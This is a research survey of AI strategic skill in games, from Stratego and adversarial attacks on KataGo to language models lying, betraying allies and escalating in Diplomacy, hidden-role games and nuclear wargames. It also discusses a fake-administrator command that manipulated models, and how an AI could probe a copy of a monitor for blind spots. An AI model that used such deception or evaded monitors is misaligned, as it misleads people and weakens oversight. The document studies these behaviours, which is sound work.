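- **Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos drew possible arrangements from these guesses and played each candidate move forward in them, for up to 40 moves. It then shifted its choice towards the moves that did best.

Sokota and colleagues measured what the search added by switching parts of it off.

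| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that guesses pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| Search with nothing holding it close to the trained strategy | 1733 |

They warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, and the margins of error for the first two versions overlap slightly. The last row is the most informative. The search tests moves against an imaginary opponent that plays like Ataraxos. When there was no limit on how far the search could depart from the trained strategy, it exploited quirks in the imaginary opponent that real opponents did not have, and Ataraxos played much worse than it did without search.

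Training used 16 high-end graphics chips for a week, then four for another four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Luck matters more in Stratego than in chess, and top players usually beat each other by thin margins. If the games had been independent, an equally matched player would have had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Niemeijer also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Another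 former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Ataraxos beat Niemeijer without studying him. It guessed what his pieces were based on where a player like itself would have put them. So a program can defeat an expert at deception without modelling that expert as an individual, even though modelling individual opponents is one of the component skills of strategic ability. Lacking this skill matters little in Stratego, because the game is zero-sum and safe play is strong play. It would matter more in a negotiation, where the outcome depends on what a particular person wants.

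Sokota and colleagues used the same design to achieve record results in two card games that involve cooperation. In Hanabi, all the players are on one side, and in the Chinese game *dou dizhu*, two players team up against a third. The rules of both games fix the sides, so players cannot change allegiance.

Other recent work also suggests that strong play can take little computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time war game with hidden information, trained in seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned by a standard method that shifts probability towards choices that led to wins, without calculating regret. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) compares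 such methods with more specialised ones, including those based on regret, in over 7,000 training runs. The specialised methods did no better. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) instead used advances in search to build the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players can't see most of the enemy's pieces.

A small university team can therefore achieve superhuman play under hidden information if it has a good simulator, a condition that Sokota and colleagues state themselves. Their simulator was built to update about 10 million boards a second and followed the rules of Stratego exactly. No one can simulate a cabinet meeting or a police investigation with that speed and accuracy, and a simulator that was slightly wrong about people would risk the same mistake as the search in the last row of the table.

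### The attacks on KataGo

A program that has a record of beating people may still be easy to beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it superhuman. Yet they were poor at Go, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that human amateurs beat them easily. No single rating can describe this circle, in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attackers and the attackers beat KataGo.

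The attacks work by luring KataGo into serious blunders. In the best-known one, the "cyclic" attack, KataGo forms a ring of connected stones, which the attacker slowly surrounds. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although a moderately good human player would see the danger. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help and beat KataGo consistently. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

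KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, and a program like it rarely builds such a ring. It could therefore keep misjudging these positions without losing many games, so training did little to correct the error. An attacker, however, can repeatedly steer games into such a position. In theory, self-play in a game like Go can reach a strategy with no such weakness, but actual programs stop well short of that. Brown and Sandholm reported something similar in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, where programs beat top players at first but later lost to people who had gained more experience against them.

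Adding the attacker's games to KataGo's training did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to contain the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and replacing its network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but all three failed when Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. As of late 2026, no published defence seems to have passed this test.

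This weakens the evidence for the other systems in this section. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a flaw in Ataraxos, and the poker professionals had 12 days to find one in Pluribus. KataGo's attackers could play it as often as they liked and used a computer to search for flaws. Ataraxos and Pluribus may have similar flaws that no human opponent had time to find.

The KataGo result is somewhat encouraging for people facing a hostile AI, because a much weaker player can beat a much stronger one by finding the right flaw. But Wang and colleagues needed a fixed copy of their opponent and unlimited attempts. People fighting an escaped AI would probably have neither, and the AI might change its behaviour after the first attack. An automated monitor guarding a company's computers is in a position more like KataGo's. If an AI can experiment on a copy of the monitor without setting off an alarm, it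 can look for blind spots in the same way, however well the monitor does on average.

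## How well do language models ally, negotiate and deceive in games of many players?

Cicero learned to negotiate from records of human games. Since 2025, researchers have had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy and similar games without training them to do so. Any skill these models have must therefore come from their general training and their harness.

### Diplomacy without special training

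A player wins Diplomacy by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets any language model play. A turn goes as follows:

1. The harness describes the board in words. For each of the model's units, it lists the adjacent territories, the nearest enemies and the nearest supply centres to capture.
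2. It adds the model's goals, its private diary and its view of each rival, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.
3. The models send one another private or public messages.
4. The harness lists every legal order, and the model picks one for each unit. If the answer is late or garbled, the harness asks again, and then leaves the unit where it is.

Even with the legal orders in front of them, the models got between 6% and 14% of their orders wrong.

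Duffy and colleagues compared 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model with 24 billion weights. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and play stopped in the game year 1925. The score was the last year the model was still alive, plus its number of supply centres, plus one point for each year it won before 1925. A model that survived to 1925 with 10 centres would score 1,935, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 1,953.

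Larger models scored higher on average, and the models with 24 billion weights scored lowest, although the margins of error overlapped. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, also tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained.

Caution may explain some of the rest. Small models often left their units standing still, as in 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions in three increasingly aggressive versions, the last of which described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of holding orders fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10 with the same weights. The comparison of the 13 models used plain instructions, so a low score there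 could reflect a tendency to hold back rather than an inability to attack well.

### Betrayal and peace

An earlier public version of the contest, with 18 models, made their different styles of play widely known. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, from June 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. It also reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray.

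The later measurements support only part of this. Duffy and colleagues took eight games from each of four models and used another language model, GPT-4o, to find the promises France made and judge whether France's next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
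| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |

Kimi-K2 broke about half of its promises overall and was still one of the two best players of the models tested. But the other top player, o3, kept good relations with its neighbours even when it had a large army, so a model didn't have to make enemies to do well. Nearly every model's relations with the other powers worsened as its territory grew. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, which fits Every's description of Claude as a peacemaker.

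Not all the broken promises were betrayals, because the judge also counted a failure to act as a breach. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally's unit it must write a correct order. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict their freedom. Errors in writing orders would produce much the same pattern, and the models got up to 14% of their orders wrong. The judge was also inconsistent, as repeated judgements of the same messages agreed 84% of the time.

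Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 did worse because it was reluctant to take territory from allies, so they ran the games again without negotiation. With negotiation, o3 had scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a gap that could easily be chance. Without it, o3 led by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance. This is consistent with their suspicion, but also with Kimi-K2 gaining more from negotiation than o3 did. They tested whether each gap was significant but not whether the two gaps differed significantly, so negotiation may not have affected the gap.

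A full game takes a lot of text, and its result depends on thousands of choices. To study one skill at a time, Duffy and colleagues devised *Critical State Analysis*, which replays a single turn many times from the same position and uses about an eightieth as much text. In their persuasion test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to change that. Three models played Turkey, with 20 attempts for each method of persuasion, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded with a power if that power stopped calling Turkey an enemy.

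Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which had almost no effect. The most effective method, at 31%, was a fake administrator's command to reply "Yes, my liege" and obey. This trick is a real danger where AI systems take messages from one another, but it is poor evidence of diplomatic skill, because it exploits the way language models follow instructions and would not fool a foreign minister. All the results come from persuading a single small model.

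### A coordinated bluff in Blood on the Clocktower

Everyone in Diplomacy knows who is playing for whom, but in a hidden-role game some players secretly belong to a hostile team, so more depends on lying and on catching liars. Patel (2026) used a complicated hidden-role game, Blood on the Clocktower, in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. Each player belongs to a good team or an evil team and has a role with a special power. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Every day the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon before the evil team has killed all the good players.

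Patel ran 386 games, at a cost of about $20,000 including the harness. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. In one game GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5:

1. The Demon, called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil.
2. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, an evil role whose power works even after the player dies. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse him. He called himself "expendable" and pointed out that the Undertaker, a good role that learns the identity of executed players, might then back Harper up.
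3. Harper accused Alex, and the good team executed him.
4. The real Undertaker truthfully told everyone that Alex had been the Baron.
5. The good players took this as proof that Harper was an honest Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and went on killing good players at night until the evil team won.

The plan worked because an honest opponent confirmed the lie. Alex had to predict what the Undertaker would learn, how the others would interpret it, and that the trust gained would be worth his own death. This combined several component skills of strategic ability, but not winning over an ally with different interests, since the two players were copies of one model and knew from the start that they were on the same side. Patel also picked this game for its cleverness, so it is evidence of what Astra can do, not of how it usually plays.

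The overall results are better evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is rated about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it would win about 92% of games between them. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, was 580 points behind Astra and so would lose 97% of games against it. Patel attributes the gains to better coordination, strategic reasoning and coherence over long games, but says the games also show limits in how current models plan and reason over long horizons.

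### Longer games and games against copies

Which model looks like the better strategist can depend on the length of the game. The mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker, a game for four players, in 1950. Players compete for coloured chips and can make any deals they like, but no deal is binding, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. The online write-up *So Long Sucker* describes 162 games among four models in January 2026.

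| Version | Typical length | GPT-OSS 120B won | Gemini 3 Flash won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips each | 17 turns | 67% | 9% |
| 7 chips each | 54 turns | 10% | 90% |

An average player would win 25% of games. In the long games, Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then announced that the bank had closed. Much of what it said was not literally false. The write-up concludes that short tests underestimate how well a model can deceive.

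A simpler possible explanation for the reversal is that Gemini won the long games largely because its rivals lost track of the game. A player in a 54-turn game has to remember who holds which chips, and some of these models could not. One commenter who tried the game found that Kimi K2 kept inventing facts about the chips and declared players eliminated who were still in the game, and the experimenter agreed that Kimi had trouble keeping track. GPT-OSS never used the private notes available to it. Another commenter noted that the game requires betrayal but not deception, since a player could openly offer a deal with a stated chance of breaking it.

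In 16 of the 162 games, four copies of Gemini played one another. None mentioned an alliance bank, but they referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly. According to the write-up, each copy won about a quarter of the games. Four identical players must average a quarter whatever they do, so the change in behaviour is more informative. The experimenter infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players, and warns that a model might likewise behave well in front of a capable evaluator and then manipulate less capable people. That would require Gemini to judge how capable its opponents are. It may instead have responded to what they said, since a copy that proposes taking turns will get a favourable answer from another copy that was about to propose the same thing.

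### Willingness, success and detection in LieCraft

Most hidden-role games assign the hostile roles, so a model that lies in them is only following instructions. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect before each of three missions. During a mission, they pass round a hand of cards and each secretly plays one. They then see which cards helped or harmed the mission, but not who played them. After some discussion, the cooperators can accuse someone of defecting. Defectors earn a large bonus if enough harmful cards appear and nobody catches them. Even five perfect cooperators would play three harmful cards through bad luck in about 9% of full missions, so a defector can blame chance.

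The same rules appear in ten settings, such as a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company. Twelve models played over 1,000 games, with at least 30 for each model in each setting. Olson and colleagues measured three things separately: how often a model chose to defect, how often it then came out ahead of the cooperators, and how accurately it accused others when it was cooperating itself. They also gave each model a TrueSkill rating for its results overall. Five of the twelve were:

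| Model | Chose to cooperate | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 78% | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 21.7 |

Claude was the least willing to deceive but the best at it, winning nearly half the time when it defected. Gemini was the most accurate at identifying defectors, yet it came second to last overall. It defected in four missions out of five, so it seldom had a chance to use that skill. Neither finding would have been visible in a test that recorded only who won.

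However, Claude's success rate as a defector is based on unusual cases. In five of the ten settings, including the hospital and the insurance company, its cooperation rate rounds to 100%. If it played equally often in each setting, more than 90% of its defections came from two of them, the fantasy quest and a story about a criminal gang in which the usual moral roles are reversed. Claude could also choose when to defect, and may have waited for missions where defecting looked advantageous. These games therefore can't show how well Claude would deceive others in the hospital setting if it were willing to.

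Olson and colleagues also altered the weights of several open models to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The altered models generally defected more, and much more in the Gemma and DeepSeek families, but they were worse at achieving their goals, so a model can become more willing to deceive without getting better at it.

### Planned lies in repeated games

A false statement can come from a plan, a change of mind or a mistake. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to separate these by asking for each decision three times. Each of five agents writes a private plan, then makes a public announcement, then chooses an action after seeing the others' announcements. Shi and colleagues classify a lie as premeditated if the agent plans one thing, announces another and carries out the plan. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six well-known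 games. They ran 20 trials of ten rounds for each of 126 combinations of game and players.

In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. If all five order the cheap dish, each earns 3 points. If one orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others 1.8. If everyone orders it, each earns 2. A diner always earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do, but the group earns the most if nobody orders it. An agent therefore has good reason to say it will order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

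How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

| Model (playing copies of itself) | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so misleading the others usually hurts the liar too. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go, so each player has a reason to mislead the rest. Because the incentive to mislead depends on the game, a single honesty score for a model would mostly reflect which games the tester chose.

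In the games with the most broken announcements, models had already described the lie in their private plans more than 90% of the time. But GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke its announcements more often over the ten rounds. Shi and colleagues think it learned to leave the sacrifice to others once it saw that they were willing to make it.

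Breaking an announcement can help the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, five copies of Llama announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one 98.4% of the time, and earned 2.99 points each, almost the maximum for the group. Five copies of GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about as often, and earned 2.00 points each.

Llama did badly when it played against other models. As the only Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.82 points a round while they averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These averages would result if GPT and Claude always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, while the others treated them as empty talk. Llama lost even more when it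 announced last, after hearing everyone else. Its losses persisted for all ten rounds, even though it saw after each round who had lied. A player this slow to adjust to betrayal would be a poor strategist in any contest with alliances.

When Claude and GPT played each other, both at first announced "cheap" but ordered "expensive". By the fourth round both truthfully announced "expensive", and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. They still didn't cooperate, and kept earning 2 points each when they could have had 3.

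The private plans are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written plan may not match the process that produces its choice. They also instructed each agent to maximise its own outcome, then asked separately what it would do and what it would say. These instructions could easily suggest to a model that the two answers might differ.

### Deception that nobody asked for

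The same group then tested whether their method had produced the planning. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where the copies gathered resources and could write whatever they liked, or nothing. The instructions gave the agents their goals as a story and did not mention strategy or deception.

| Agents' goals | Deceptive share of messages |
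|---|---|
| Shared by all | 28.65% |
| Competing | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

Agents with the same goals deceived each other most often, partly because competing agents stopped talking and hoarded resources. Outright fabrication became two to seven times as common in later rounds, as the settlement ran out of supplies. Only about a fifth of the deceptive rounds among agents with shared goals involved a plan to deceive, compared with about four-fifths among competing agents. Some of the false messages from agents with shared goals may therefore have been closer to careless reporting than to scheming. Competing agents mostly planned to deceive by withholding information. Depending on the agents' goals, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message.

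In *When Agents Lie* every agent had to announce something, so an agent that wanted to hide its intentions had to lie, whereas in this simulation it could keep quiet. Checking messages for falsehoods would therefore miss most planned deception. The evidence comes from one model in one simulation, but it fits Gemini's behaviour in the chip game and Olson and colleagues' finding that models deceived mostly by steering or shifting blame, and rarely by stating falsehoods.

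Two other experiments compared agents with and without permission to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents managed industry, armies and natural resources, and the experimenters falsely told them that common resources would regenerate. The agents deceived each other even without permission. Permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had less effect on direct betrayal. *Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents that bid against one another for work. These agents also deceived by default, and permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 on the experimenters' measure. The agents did not win more often, so permission increased their propensity to lie without making them better strategists.

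### Deceivers against detectors

People who supervise AI systems need to know whether models are improving faster at deceiving than at catching deception. An overall rating can't show this because it combines the two skills. According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in Patel's games comes from playing on the good team, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models are nearly equal when they play evil. Much of the progress in this benchmark may therefore be in resisting deception.

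Clocktower Radio, a separate benchmark for the same game, has each pair of models swap sides and publishes each model's win rate on both sides. Its two leaders in spring 2026 had almost identical ratings, 1,747 for Kimi K2.6 and 1,743 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and only 58% as evil. If the difference is real, MiMo would be better at guarding against an intruder and Kimi would be more dangerous as one. But Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so chance could easily account for the difference. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also scores the two sides separately. It gives each of seven models one Elo rating for playing a wolf and another for playing a villager in Werewolf, a simpler hidden-role game.

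In LieCraft, models that were better at spotting defectors were generally also better at defecting. This makes sense if both skills depend on working out what other players believe. The link suggests that developers will find it hard to train a good detector without also producing a good deceiver. But Olson and colleagues tested only twelve models and didn't check whether the link remained after controlling for general ability.

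These results don't establish which side has the advantage outside games, because designers of hidden-role games adjust the rules until both teams have a fair chance. They change the number of hostile players or the information that honest players receive. Olson and colleagues searched systematically for rewards that would make both roles worth choosing. When good and evil teams of evenly matched models win about equally often, the balance is partly a result of the game's design.

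The best-known contests publish less detail. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced that the company's public platform, which already ranked models at chess, would add Werewolf to test social deduction and poker to test calculated risk. Google also presents the games as a safe place to study how agents behave before deployment. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all three games in early February 2026. Google, which runs the contest, also makes both models. The standings predate GPT-6 Astra.

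### Missing human players

None of the rankings in these studies includes people. Duffy and colleagues tested models against Devstral-Small, Patel tested them against one another, and LieCraft and both studies by Shi and colleagues used only models. Cicero did play people, but it was a specialised system. The closest thing to a human result is from the commenter who tried So Long Sucker and reported that the models were confused and more or less let them win.

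Without human players, a large gap between two models doesn't show that either is good by human standards. Elo predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so Patel's ratings would look the same whether Astra were far better or far worse than an experienced group of Clocktower players. Wins over weak opponents are also poor evidence of skill against people. A lie that fools Mistral-Small might not fool a person, and Gemini's alliance bank took chips from models that couldn't remember how many they had. People would also bring habits that models may lack, such as holding a grudge from an earlier game or noticing that the most trusted player has survived every night.

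## How do language models do in simulated wars, civilisations and markets?

In Diplomacy, a player picks from a fixed list of legal orders and can win in only one way. Governments and companies have far more freedom, so researchers have also tested models in longer contests with fewer restrictions. Some last for hundreds of turns or thousands of messages, so a model that loses track of its plan will be beaten by one that doesn't. Most have an economy, so money or land won now provides resources for the next move. Some let players write their moves in free text, so nobody can work through all the possible replies. Others offer several ways to win, so a player has to find out which one each rival is pursuing.

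### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country has more warheads and the other has a much larger army. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Each pair played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model did four things:

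1. It assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced publicly what it was going to do.
4. It privately chose what to do, which could be something else.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 0 for pulling back to the starting line and 450 for a limited nuclear strike. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that led by 5 points of territory won outright. When a side chose an option numbered 125 or higher, where the nuclear options began, an accident could move its action up by one to three steps, and only that side knew it was an accident.

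| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average forecast error | Actions that matched the announcement | Games in which it reached 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 50% | 79% |

(The wins leave out the games between copies.)

Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate. Claude came within 50 points of its rival's action 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. But the actions are unevenly spaced on the scale, with everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war between 3 and 100, so a model that predicted sanctions (30) would count as nearly right if its rival began a ground offensive (70).

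The average also doesn't show which errors decided games. With one turn left in a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won by a knockout.

Payne describes Claude as a cunning deceiver that built trust at low stakes and broke it at high ones. When its actions were below 200 on the scale, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. Actions between 200 and 500 exceeded the announcements 70% of the time, and actions above 500 did so 60% of the time. Part of this pattern comes from the method. An action counts as a match if it lands within 50 points of the announcement, which is easier at the bottom of the scale, where the options are close together, than at the top, where neighbouring options are usually 100 or more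 apart. Sorting turns by the action taken also contributes to the pattern, because the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed what was announced. According to Payne's account of the procedure, each side learned the other's announcement only after both had acted. If so, an announcement could build or ruin a side's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied.

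### How deadlines changed GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78, about the level of a full conventional assault, to 200, between moving nuclear weapons forward and setting one off as a demonstration. The other two models' averages changed by 11 points or less.

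In one game with a deadline, two sides competed for mining rights that would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and had no later turn to recover. It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. A last turn changes the calculation for any competent player because the rival can't retaliate. GPT-5.2's restraint may therefore have depended on expecting more turns, and a test that never reached a final turn would not have shown this.

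In another game, against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it announced several nuclear strikes and chose to launch them, and an accident escalated them into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because it had learned to discount GPT-5.2's announcements. Payne says GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, but leaves open whether it did so on purpose. Unlike Harper's lie in Blood on the Clocktower, the final announcement that caught Gemini by surprise was true.

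Deadlines may not be the whole explanation. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, including one with a warning that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. There were also few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances, a split as uneven as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 in 8 would still occur about 6% of the time, so the change in its actions is better evidence than the change in its results.

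### Escalating is not the same as playing well

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose an option numbered 450 or higher. Payne reports this as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while King's College London's own summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, gives 95% as the share in which models threatened strikes. Two of the options above 450 are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly.

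These figures describe what the models tended to do under Payne's rules, which reward escalation. Choosing the higher option gains territory, so a concession loses it almost by definition. A threat to destroy cities counts for much less until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who relies on such threats has a reason to strike first. The models lost forces in the fighting, but civilian deaths did not reduce anyone's score.

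A player can therefore win by this measure and do badly by others. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns, neither went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons, and they finished almost level. Payne calls GPT-5.2's conduct in the open-ended games pathologically passive, but this game had the best outcome of the 21 for the people living in the two countries.

The nuclear moves also mostly failed as threats. The rival backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For Schelling, the point of a threat is to avoid having to carry it out, so by that standard these were poor threats, even though they gained territory. Escalating at the first setback would serve an AI attempting a takeover even less well, because it would alert everyone who could stop it.

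League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got quite different behaviour from a wargame of their own. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had an old border dispute that had become a military crisis. League and Dawson ran three versions, a few times each:

- The AI players set their own aims. They avoided war, though they set off some nuclear weapons as demonstrations.
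- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

Some analysts blame escalation on training data, which they believe contains a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that it may come from the game's objectives instead, but add that a few runs aren't enough to decide between the two explanations. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no goals at first, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. One could find out by running the same crisis in four versions, with and without a set goal and with and without a menu.

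Payne's results suggest the objectives can't be the only cause. In one scenario about a country's credibility with its allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 kept the crisis calm for 40. The rules and story were the same, so the model made a difference too. Neither experiment had a third country, so neither tested the coalitions that decide many real crises.

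### The agent that overlooked France

The strategy game Civilization VI has six ways to win: science, culture, conquest, religion, diplomacy and total score. A player who watches only a rival's army can therefore lose to a rival that wins through culture. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes CivBench, which lets language models play the game. A developer of AI for governments built it after writing a quiz on British government, on which GPT-5 scored 99.26%. The developer concluded that the quiz tested recall and not whether a model could carry out a plan.

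Midway through one game, the agent was ahead, with the leading trade network and alliances on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory. But French culture had been spreading into every city for about a hundred turns, and by the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, through a different type of victory from the cultural one the agent was trying to block.

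The agent did well at everything it measured but failed to notice an opponent's plan. It then escalated as far as the game allowed, which didn't change the result. In a contest with several ways to win, a player can't tell how far ahead it is from its own progress alone.

The harness explains part of the failure. People playing Civilization see the map, the alerts and the moving armies without asking for them. The agent had 76 tools and saw only what it requested, so it could miss an enemy soldier two tiles from its city unless it requested a list of units that turn. The developer calls this the "sensorium effect". In another game, the agent, playing as India, built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, although it had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

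But deciding what to check is a strategic skill. In a real conflict between an AI and the police, nobody would give either side a daily report on the other. To tell whether the model lost to France through poor scouting or poor judgement, a tester could give the same model a summary of each rival's progress towards all six victories on every turn. If it still lost, its judgement would be at fault, whereas a win would show that the problem was its scouting.

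### Allies, several enemies and the chance to study replays

*RTSGameBench* varies the number of parties in Beyond All Reason, a war game in which thousands of units can fight on one map. A model plays in a duel, two against two, on a team of three against four, or in a free-for-all among four players. The game's built-in programs control the other players. The leading models struggled where people succeed, especially when they had to work with allies or face several opponents at once.

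The game pauses while the model decides, so slow thinking can't explain this result as it did for Kimi-K2-Thinking in the real-time version of STAR. The models also didn't have to steer each soldier, because the benchmark's harness lets them group units and give each group a conditional plan, such as what to do after a battle. The harness also keeps a memory of earlier fights. Models did better with this harness than with others, but they were still weak with allies and multiple enemies. The opponents also play at fixed levels of difficulty, which should make them easier to learn than people are.

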